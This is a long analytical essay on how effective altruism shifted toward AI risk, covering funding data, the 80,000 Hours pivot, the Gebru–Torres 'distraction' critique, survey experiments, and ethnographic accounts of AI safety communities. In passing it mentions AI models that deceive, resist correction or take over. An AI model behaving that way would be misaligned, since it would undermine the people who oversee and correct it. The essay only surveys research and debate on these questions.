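The FTX Future Fund came too late to start the shift, and it was less focused on AI than people tend to remember. A reader's tally in *Historical EA funding data* attributes about $97 million of the fund's early grants to longtermist causes, including $30 million for biosecurity and $20 million for AI. Another $34 million went to effective altruism itself, more than the $30.4 million that all funders had spent on building the movement in 2020 and 2021 combined. Animal welfare looked poorer as a result, with its expected share of 2022 funding falling to about 5%, the lowest since 2015. The share fell partly because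 total funding grew and partly because Open Philanthropy had made several large animal welfare grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years.

The years after FTX's collapse provide the best evidence on whether funders led the shift. Between 2022 and 2024, longtermist funding fell by 13% and animal welfare funding by 23%, yet AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes that members of the movement rated more highly in 2024 than in 2022. Support for animal welfare therefore rose while its funding fell. The case of AI is less clear, because funding for AI may have grown even as total longtermist funding shrank. But the very large AI grants of 2025 and 2026 can't have caused members to rate AI as highly as global health, because members already did so before those grants were made.

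Berger's history also fits badly with the idea that the funder set the direction for everyone else. He spent most of his time at the foundation on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. In his letter he says that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Each year he expected AI progress to slow down, and it did not. He also notes that extrapolating from a run of rising numbers is how bubbles form.

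### What leaders wanted

Leaders' preferences changed less than their critics might expect. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run and fund movement-building organisations. On average, they would give 45.2% of the movement's resources over the next five years to longtermist causes, 23.8% to near-term causes that help animals and 22.6% to near-term causes that help people. In a more detailed breakdown, they gave 26.8% to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farm animal welfare.

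Leaders in a 2019 survey had given AI about the same share. Over the next five years, which included the release of ChatGPT, the leaders' average for global health rose from about 11% to 16%, and for farm animals from under 10% to 15%. Different people attended the two meetings, and 25 answers ranging from 5% to 45% for AI are too few and too varied for fine comparisons. Still, there is no sign in these figures that leaders kept demanding more for AI at the expense of other causes.

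Members wanted to give nearly as much to AI as leaders did, 23% in a survey a year earlier, and about as much to animals. The two groups disagreed most about people alive now, to whom members in 2024 would have given 37% of resources, 14 points more than leaders would. Supporters of global health are therefore right if they suspect that leaders care less about the cause than ordinary members do, but grants have not matched the leaders' preferences. In the grant records for 2025, global health got more than twice the share that either group wanted. Animal advocacy got about 7%, although leaders wanted almost 24% and members wanted a similar share.

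This is because neither group controls the budget. Moskovitz and Tuna decide how to give away their own money, and GiveWell raises hundreds of millions of dollars from people who have never filled in an effective altruism survey. Smaller funders can be more lopsided. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, gave 86% of its $34 million round in 2025 to AI safety, according to another summary on the Longterm Wiki. But the round was about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI that year.

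Many leaders also wanted AI safety to be more independent of effective altruism. They agreed strongly that it should include many more people from outside the movement, that top universities should have separate groups for the two, and that most outreach about AI should not mention effective altruist ideas. On average, they slightly disagreed that AI safety should be promoted more than other effective altruist ideas. Agreement with that statement had fallen by more than a point on a seven-point scale since 2023, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But the organisers had chosen the 2024 attendees with branding and funding in mind, and Rethink Priorities warned that the difference in who attended might explain the drop.

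### The 80,000 Hours decision

The clearest case of one cause displacing others is in how staff spend their time. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that 80,000 Hours would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The organisation thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that laws and norms were not yet fixed, and that too few people were working on the risks. It had ranked AI first since 2016, but its programmes had varied in how much attention they gave it.

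80,000 Hours planned to keep its old articles online but do little or no research on careers in causes other than AI, and it acknowledged that those causes would be "more neglected" as a result. Jobs unrelated to AI would stay on its job board if they met a higher standard, because listing one does not stop the staff from listing another. Writing an article about nuclear weapons, however, takes time away from writing one about AI. 80,000 Hours would judge new work by how much it would help AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify.

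A member called Rocky replied that the new direction was valuable but that the old organisation should also exist. Rocky argued that no small project could quickly replace thirteen years of reputation, search rankings and trust, and that people who came to the site without believing in AGI would have a harder time finding their way to other causes. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name. 80,000 Hours answered that it had considered this and might still do it, but saw the main question as how to use the staff and website it already had. It also thought the site would be misleading if it did not reflect how urgent its staff considered AI.

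That second reason is strong given the movement's history, because critics had for years accused effective altruists of advertising poverty relief while preferring AI. Binksmith, replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours, hoped that an open focus on AGI would make the organisation's views more transparent. People who use the site will not be surprised by that focus later, but Rocky has still lost a source of advice on other causes.

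Other members objected to how the decision was made. The forum post *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, by a self-described young newcomer, accepted that the change might be right but found the lack of consultation worrying. Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to its broader mission if, for instance, AI investment collapsed or models failed to reach a named benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its plan was failing, but had not named any. The request was reasonable, and would have been easy to grant if the staff were as confident as they sounded.

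A deeper complaint was that 80,000 Hours had existed to compare causes and was now treating the comparison as finished. Koehler, who also works there, answered that organisations have always had to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That defence is stronger for a malaria charity, which nobody criticises for ignoring AI, than for an adviser whose reputation came from helping people choose between causes such as malaria and AI.

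Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and donated more than $20 million to it up to 2025, according to an encyclopedia entry, *80,000 Hours*. That gives the funder influence, but there is no sign that it ordered the change. Berger writes in his letter that he came to accept a faster timetable mainly in the months before March 2026, a year after 80,000 Hours had acted.

In his October 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. This would include problems that AI safety researchers had mostly left alone, such as the moral status of AI systems and the danger that a small group would use AI to seize power. Some people thought the movement should instead fade away now that AI safety had its own institutions, and others wanted it to return to global health and animals. MacAskill wanted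 work on the older causes to continue, but this is only partly reassuring for someone who cares about malaria, because students would have more problems to choose from, and nearly all the new ones concern AI.

### Jobs, conferences and forum posts

Effective altruists' careers have shifted towards AI more than their opinions have. About 630 people in the 2024 EA Survey worked for effective altruist organisations or otherwise worked directly on a cause. Of these, 42% worked on AI risk, 19% on global health and 18% on animal welfare, and respondents could name more than one cause. Members would have given AI less than a quarter of the movement's money. Part of the gap exists because AI safety needs researchers, while GiveWell's charities need donations and hire many people in Africa and Asia who would never see the survey.

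AI safety became the most common topic on the EA Forum in March 2023 and remained so for the rest of the year. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of every post from that year, attributes this to the release of GPT-4 and the open letter that called for a pause. Animal welfare also rose, from 7.9% of posts to 13.9%, and global health from 9.9% to 14.7%. Their shares could grow because the many posts about FTX and other scandals at the start of the year later subsided. According to the same analysis, counts of posts exaggerate how much of the movement's work concerns AI, because anyone can produce an opinion about AI, while few people can comment usefully on a nutrition trial.

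The evidence on conference programmes is anecdotal. One person who had raised money for animal charities for 12 years recalled conferences with whole floors and many panels on animal welfare, and said that by 2026 an attendee would be lucky to find one. Over a similar period, members' support for animal welfare rose. If the recollection is accurate, the people who choose speakers were moving away from members' preferences. Counting the sessions in old programmes could test this.

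People who feel this loss often miss like-minded company more than funding. One former enthusiast wrote in 2025 that the movement they had loved, which focused mainly on poverty, then on animals, and only marginally on AGI, had ended around 2018. Another member sympathised but doubted that effective altruists were spending less on poverty and animals than they had in 2015 or 2018, and on the figures above, that member was right. But someone who wants to spend an evening talking about malaria can still feel the loss when everyone else in the room works on AI.

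Other groups may take up some of the work that 80,000 Hours gave up. Coefficient Giving (2026) is nearly tripling the money available to groups that promote effective giving and careers. Those groups moved about $300 million in 2025. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts more than 70 organisations that direct donations in this way. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers advise people who want to work on other causes, though both have much smaller audiences than 80,000 Hours.

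### Money from Anthropic

The next large change may come from people who became rich by building AI. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Much of this wealth is hard to spend until the shares can be sold. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy, though it says nobody knows how much money will arrive or when. It is helping its grantees grow, partly so that they can use the money well.

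Even donors who lean heavily towards AI could leave other causes better off. If they gave, for example, $1 billion a year and half went to AI, the other half would exceed three quarters of what Coefficient Giving spent outside AI in 2025. If it all went to AI, Coefficient Giving might decide that AI needed its money less and move some of its own budget to global health. But it might not, because it currently sees more good AI projects than it has the staff to fund.

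New money from people who own part of Anthropic would create a conflict of interest for AI safety groups that judge whether the company is behaving responsibly, because they would depend on its owners for funding. The groups might stay independent, but outsiders would have reason to question whether they had.

More money also does not increase the number of experienced people. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries. A charity working on malaria or chicken welfare could therefore lose its best candidates to AI safety even as its budget grows, especially now that the movement's main careers service is recruiting for that field.

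## Has concern with extinction drawn attention from AI's present harms?

Supporters of global health complain that AI safety has taken money and people from their cause. Many people in AI ethics complain instead that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI systems already cause, such as matching an innocent man's face to a police photograph or turning down a job applicant because of her sex.

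The complaint that concern with extinction distracts from AI's present harms is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract from more pressing issues. The complaint became common in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

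### What Gebru and Torres claim

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Wired published the essay on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

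Gebru wrote that "research priorities follow the funding," and most of her evidence concerns money. OpenAI's founders had committed $1 billion to building AGI that would benefit everyone, and in her account its GPT-3 model set off a race to build larger models that produce hateful text and disinformation. Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from billionaires she links to effective altruism. A NeurIPS safety workshop sponsored by the FTX Future Fund advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, more than she had seen in any academic discipline.

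Gebru therefore accuses AI safety of speeding up the construction of harmful systems and of changing what researchers study. Only the second charge is about distraction. The first has some support, since the Singularity Summit and Open Philanthropy helped DeepMind and OpenAI get early funding. But one of her own examples looks more like ordinary competition than an effect of worrying about extinction. OpenAI dropped its ban on sharing realistic computer-generated faces after newer companies such as Stability AI called such measures paternalistic.

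In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a longer account in *First Monday*. They call the ideas they criticise TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to spreading through space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

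Part of the paper traces these ideas to eugenics, which Francis Galton founded in the nineteenth century with the aim of improving the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres connect the other six ideologies to it. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they add that these communities have many members in common, expect either paradise or apocalypse, and care about IQ much as the eugenicists did.

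The link between eugenics and transhumanism is sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, and researchers don't reject survey analyses for that reason. An idea's ancestry may help to explain its followers' blind spots, but it cannot show whether AI is dangerous or whether warnings about AI take attention from other issues.

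The paper's claims about effects could be true even if its history were wrong. Gebru and Torres argue that companies pursuing AGI build systems meant for every task, which nobody can test properly because they have no defined purpose. In their view, these systems use a great deal of energy and harm marginalised groups most, and companies that present AGI as a safety problem can pose as guardians of humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for what their products do now. They also argue that the race to build AGI diverts resources and attention from more useful research.

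Most of these effects come from building AGI or promising it, not from warning about it. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Someone who campaigns to stop AGI would reject that excuse as firmly as Gebru does.

Gebru and Torres treat hope and fear about AI as two forms of the same outlook, which they label TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label identifies assumptions that opponents share. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both regard AI as one of the technologies that will decide the future. Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who believes one of the seven ideologies it covers believes them all, when plenty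 of effective altruists fear AI without being transhumanists. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

### The distraction argument in four steps

People who make the distraction argument usually state it in a sentence. Written out, it has four steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
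|---|---|
| Attention is limited | A total that grows slowly or not at all, such as committee time, news space or grants for work on AI |
| Warnings of extinction capture much of it | Counts of articles, hearings and grants |
| Present harms get less than they otherwise would have | A comparison with similar readers, newspapers or legislatures that did not encounter the warnings |
| Protection suffers | Laws, enforcement or safeguards that became weaker or later because attention had moved |

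Evidence for the second step is easy to find and is often mistaken for evidence for the third. An article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, but it may equally replace one about football. It may also get an editor interested in AI, which leads the newspaper to run more articles about hiring software later.

The argument also doesn't establish whether a shift of attention would be bad. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept all four steps and still think the shift justified. Attention to extinction will seem wasted to anyone who considers the danger imaginary, even if bias gets as much attention as before. Brennan similarly argues that Torres's quarrel with longtermists depends on whether AI really might kill everyone within a few decades.

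### What readers worry about after extinction headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the third step on individual readers. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

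Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

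The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings, with p-values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values for the number of tests because, with 69 preregistered hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance. A low p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
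| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Five of the six estimates for immediate harm also rose, though most of these changes could be chance. The sixth fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, so it deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the third experiment, based on the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with only a very small loss of concern. Whichever headlines they had read,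 participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that fear makes readers forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence against Gebru's version of the argument, because the experiments measured what individuals worried about just after reading, not what legislators or funders did. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a senator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. The first two experiments also asked people to rank harms, which forces a choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than following the news for months.

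In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, a weaker claim than the article's title makes. Readers in AI safety tended to prefer the stronger claim. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post's broader idea, that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI usually becomes more likely to worry about others, fits most of the estimates in the table but doesn't cover budgets.

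It is also unclear how much public attention extinction warnings capture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They come from advocacy and communications groups and want the public to press for rules on AI, so they had no obvious motive to play down a message that worked. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

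### Newspapers, laws and grants

There is some evidence that the press took up existential themes, but little that it covered present harms less as a result. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines to show that alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes. To test whether present harms lost coverage, someone would have to count articles on discrimination or surveillance before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher in the months after the warnings than in the months before, which distraction would not explain. However, ChatGPT was raising interest in AI generally at the time, and searches might have risen further without the warnings.

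The clearest case of extinction dominating an official agenda is the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Whether that was a reasonable division of work or an evasion depends on whether those processes function.

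Two days before the summit, by contrast, President Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its protections against both present harms and dangerous capabilities. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act that year, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

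None of this rules out a loss of attention to present harms, because nobody knows what legislators would have done if they had never heard warnings about extinction. Surveys of officials could help. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but any change between those years would reflect the release of ChatGPT as well as the warnings.

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, and they think the division has spread to policy documents. They say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics left out catastrophic risks. Their criticism of the safety report is too harsh, since the report has a section on bias and also covers privacy, copyright and jobs.

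Funders of AI ethics kept supporting it after extinction became news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's previous grants to the same groups. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a time period.

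AI safety receives much more money from Coefficient Giving alone. This gap supports Gebru's complaint about whose priorities shape the field, but it doesn't show that AI ethics lost money. Donors who gave because they feared extinction would probably otherwise have funded work on pandemics or malaria rather than algorithmic bias.

It is more plausible that concern with extinction has drawn researchers away from present harms. A doctoral student who might have studied discrimination in hiring can now get a stipend, a mentor and free computing to study deception in language models. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has grown quickly since 2019. Counting ethics papers over the same years would show whether their share fell, and following students who had offers from both fields would help explain why.

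### Two fields that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main subject was something else. Of the remaining papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and 609, or 9.5%, contained both. The safety terms include "interpretability" and "jailbreaking", so many of the "safety" authors may never have worried about extinction.

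Roytburg and Miller report that a small elite connects AI safety and AI ethics research, but little of this pattern is specific to the divide between them, because a few prolific people connect most of any research network. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9%.

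The distance they measure between the two fields is also less stark than it appears, because ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. The two fields are still further apart than chance would make them, since shuffling the labels raises the 16.9% to 21.5%.

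Even complete separation between the two fields would not show that one had drawn attention from the other. Physicists and historians rarely write papers together, but that isn't evidence that physics distracts people from history. Separation does mean that each side can hold an oversimplified view of the other for years without a colleague to correct it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers cover each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

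| Attitude to the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its framing | 26 | 6 |
| Sets its concerns alongside its own without much engagement | 24 | 48 |
| Engages with it and combines their concerns | 21 | 38 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The other 95.4% of papers fall under "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension. That description can't fit most of them, since an engineer writing about noisy data, for example, has no reason to mention the tension. The scoring was also uncertain. The two researchers checked all the papers first placed in the rare groups and 100 of the rest, and at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own judgements.

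Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side outright, but three quarters of ethics papers never mentioned safety. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often, though usually in passing. An ethics researcher could fairly see a passing mention, such as a sentence about fairness in the introduction to a paper on deceptive models, as politeness rather than engagement.

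Money and rivalry help keep the fields apart, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns against treating them as the whole explanation, because the two sides also differ in their values, tests and what they accept as knowledge. For example, a safety researcher may want to see a failure in a controlled test of a model, while an ethics researcher may think the test misses the point because the harm depends on who uses the model and on whom.

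### Attempts to join them

Someone reposted Gebru's essay on the EA Forum and suggested that members keep a database of misinformation about their movement. Another member advised against the database. A third thought Gebru was wrong that investors had captured effective altruism, but proposed answering her by working on the problems she raised, including the carbon footprint of AI, propaganda and the exploitation of people who label data. Some academics have since tried to make such work easier by showing that AI safety and AI ethics already share problems.

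In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer reviewed. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The least common type of risk was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction. They argue that presenting safety as mainly about extinction shuts out researchers who want AI to be safe but don't fear extinction, misleads the public and gives people who doubt the danger a reason to oppose safety measures in general.

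The review's sample favors that conclusion. It was drawn from papers with words such as "safe" and "robust" in the title, abstract or keywords, and it left out forums and most company research, where people who worry about extinction often publish. The review shows that a large body of safety engineering exists without them, but it can't show how the people who call themselves the AI safety community spend their time.

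Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose to settle the dispute by defining AI safety to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether it concerns bias, privacy, misinformation or runaway systems. They argue that a field's boundary affects who is invited to advise governments and which projects funders consider, and that a wider boundary would let funders compare all efforts on their merits. Funders would still have to weigh harm that is certain for some people against a disputed chance of killing everyone, and the two sides disagree most about that comparison.

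In their more modest 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh look for research problems that the communities share. They find several, such as explaining how a model reaches its decisions, checking whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and tracing where training data came from. They leave aside whether the communities or their philosophies can be reconciled, and concede that it may be better if they aren't, since separate groups can pursue different ideas. The fields overlap most directly on how to give a system human values. Methods for teaching a model what people prefer appear in a quarter of the papers that combine the fields and in over a third of those that reject the other side's framing, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. One group uses these methods to ask whose values a model should learn, and the other doubts that anyone can combine conflicting values into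 a single target.

Much of the rest of safety research has no such common ground yet. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 papers that combine the fields do. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that would require a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat groups fairly. Researchers from both fields could work on it together, although a company with one testing team would still have to decide which failure to fix first.

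## What observers have found inside the communities

Surveys and grant records show what members believe and who pays them, but finding out whether a young researcher in Berkeley feels able to tell her colleagues that they are wrong takes interviews or ethnography, in which an observer spends time with the people being studied. Elmore (2019), in *I want an ethnography of EA*, proposed that effective altruists commission an ethnography of themselves. She thought more debate would not settle many of their biggest disagreements, because these came down to values or to how real a catastrophe felt. An observer might notice motives that made a belief attractive whether or not it was true. She saw a greater need for this as the movement turned towards longtermism, where few predictions could be tested soon.

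### Academic fieldwork

Few academic studies based on fieldwork have followed, and most are student dissertations about effective altruists, not alignment researchers. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott write in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that effective altruism has been "seldom studied" as a way of giving. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examined forums, forecasts, papers and prizes, not daily life. Paust, a doctoral student in anthropology, is researching how people become effective altruists.

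For *Effective altruism as a lifestyle movement*, a master's thesis in sociology, Mikkola interviewed eight current or former members of the Helsinki group in early 2021. She was an outsider who followed the group's online chat and attended one virtual meeting. One of the eight interviewees wrote the English summary and so chose which findings to include.

Mikkola concluded that effective altruism resembles veganism, because people pursue social change mainly through their own daily choices. Members of such movements often take pride in their virtue, but the Helsinki members felt pressure instead and stressed that they were ordinary people. One did not always have the energy to choose an informative lecture over junk on Netflix. Another despaired of having any impact because the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended were out of reach. Someone else understood barely half the words at their first meeting.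 One member rejected longtermism, saying they were not an anime hero who saves all of humanity. The pressure in these accounts came more from high standards than from any demand to agree about AI.

*Radical consequence and heretical knots*, an unpublished dissertation by Artus (2018), describes effective altruists in London. One woman relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. Another thanked the group and left because the future it offered did not fit the person she wanted to be. *Being an EA*, an undergraduate dissertation by Wiaterek, a member of the movement, draws on a few cases from 2022 and 2023 and calls effective altruism a lifestyle movement.

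*Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement* is another undergraduate thesis, for which Jurczyk asked 17 people involved in the movement what stops altruistic values from fading. Friends with the same values came first on her list of six factors, followed by the absence of competing commitments such as a family. This fits the view that social ties sustain belief, but the findings reflect members' own opinions about what keeps them committed, and the sample was unlikely to include people whose values had already faded.

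### Friends, colleagues and status in Berkeley

The most detailed account of alignment researchers' social lives comes from a visitor who went to Berkeley in February 2023 with questions about which opinions people found hard to voice. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked casually with about 30, and turned the experiences of around ten into 23 short anonymous portraits, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the people worked on AI alignment to some extent. The visitor chose portraits that seemed typical or surprising, so they can't show how common any experience is.

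Some people felt great relief on arriving. One graduate, who came for an AI safety programme, had spent years among people who did not seem to care whether humanity survived. After a week in Berkeley he felt he had come home. But another young researcher was so intimidated by the talent around him that he avoided asking questions, for fear that potential mentors would think he was stupid.

People also had to present their ideas in the right form. One man developed his thoughts through free association, parables and anecdotes. Before posting on LessWrong, he rewrote them with citations and explicit arguments because he expected readers to dismiss the originals. Another kept half-formed ideas to himself until he thought they could withstand criticism. This convention makes arguments easier to check, but it favours people who already think in that style and may discourage others from raising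 doubts that are vague but correct.

Work and friendship overlapped, so holding some opinions could put a job or friendship at risk. One researcher had misgivings when Anthropic received computing power from Google, but did not tell his friends there, partly because he might apply for a job at the company. A former employee of an alignment organisation turned "management was terrible" into mild remarks about leadership. A third man wanted to ask whether effective altruism was bad overall, but avoided the question because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement and he feared losing them. He was trying to make friends outside it so that he could think about the question properly.

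The overlap also helped people. A chance conversation with an established professional got one newcomer into an office party he had not known about, where he met several leading researchers. A newcomer who missed that conversation would have missed the party and might never have heard about it.

One interviewee noticed that people explained their life decisions with arguments and played down social reasons, so he did not always know whether to believe them. Surveys that ask members why they changed their minds have the same problem.

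Months later, the visitor asked the subjects whether they still stood by their portraits. They stood by 11, felt more strongly about three, supported six less than before and no longer supported three. Five of the six portraits about holding back at work had lost some or all of their subject's support. Those people may have become more willing to speak up, or they may have grown less comfortable with a private complaint as publication approached.

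Berkeley's community may be unusually intense. A reader who had worked there for stints of up to six weeks recalled that at nearly every social event, over a quarter of the guests came from the same office, and at any moment over a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. The reader had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that women are usually scarce at Lighthaven, the converted Berkeley hotel that rationalists use as a conference centre and clubhouse.

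Worrying about AI does not always raise a person's status, even in the Bay Area. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and thinks this steers scarce talent away from safety. A researcher who feels pressure to worry at a rationalist party might therefore feel the opposite pressure at a start-up.

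### How far people in AI safety agree

In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) found more disagreement than he expected about the danger from AI and how to avert it. This is some evidence that social pressure has not made opinion in the field uniform. McLean, who worked in communications at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose interviewees for variety of opinion and background, for seniority, and because he could reach them.

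Choosing people for their variety exaggerates disagreement, but nobody from MIRI was available, so one distinctive set of views is missing. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so an outsider can learn nothing from their agreement on that point.

Seven of the 17 broadly accepted the familiar story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that unreliable AI systems would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, causing the economy to collapse.

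McLean also asked what the field would have done in a world where its work had prevented a catastrophe.

| How AI safety might prevent catastrophe | People who emphasised it | People reported as opposed or unenthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical solutions | 8 | None |
| Regulation | 7 | 2 |
| Spreading concern for safety among AI developers | 6 | None |
| Better general understanding of AI | 4 | None |
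| Slowing AI development | 3 | 1 |

These are minimum figures because the conversations covered different topics, and some people may have supported regulation, for example, without mentioning it. Even so, no single answer was given by a majority. People who call their work AI safety may be trying to invent a technique, pass a law or change engineers' habits, and they may disagree about which disaster they are trying to prevent.

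They also criticised their own field freely. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract argument, and five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, though all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Many let McLean print their names beside their complaints. He had looked for senior people, which helps explain why they spoke openly when people in the Berkeley portraits kept silent. An established researcher can call the movement's record harmful and keep his job, but a newcomer who needs a reference might not take the risk.

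### High-control groups and harassment

A few small groups on the edges of the rationalist community went badly wrong. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The worst known case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Another is Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader is accused of rape. A third is Leverage Research, which hosted the first Effective Altruism Summit. Some of its teams came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals.

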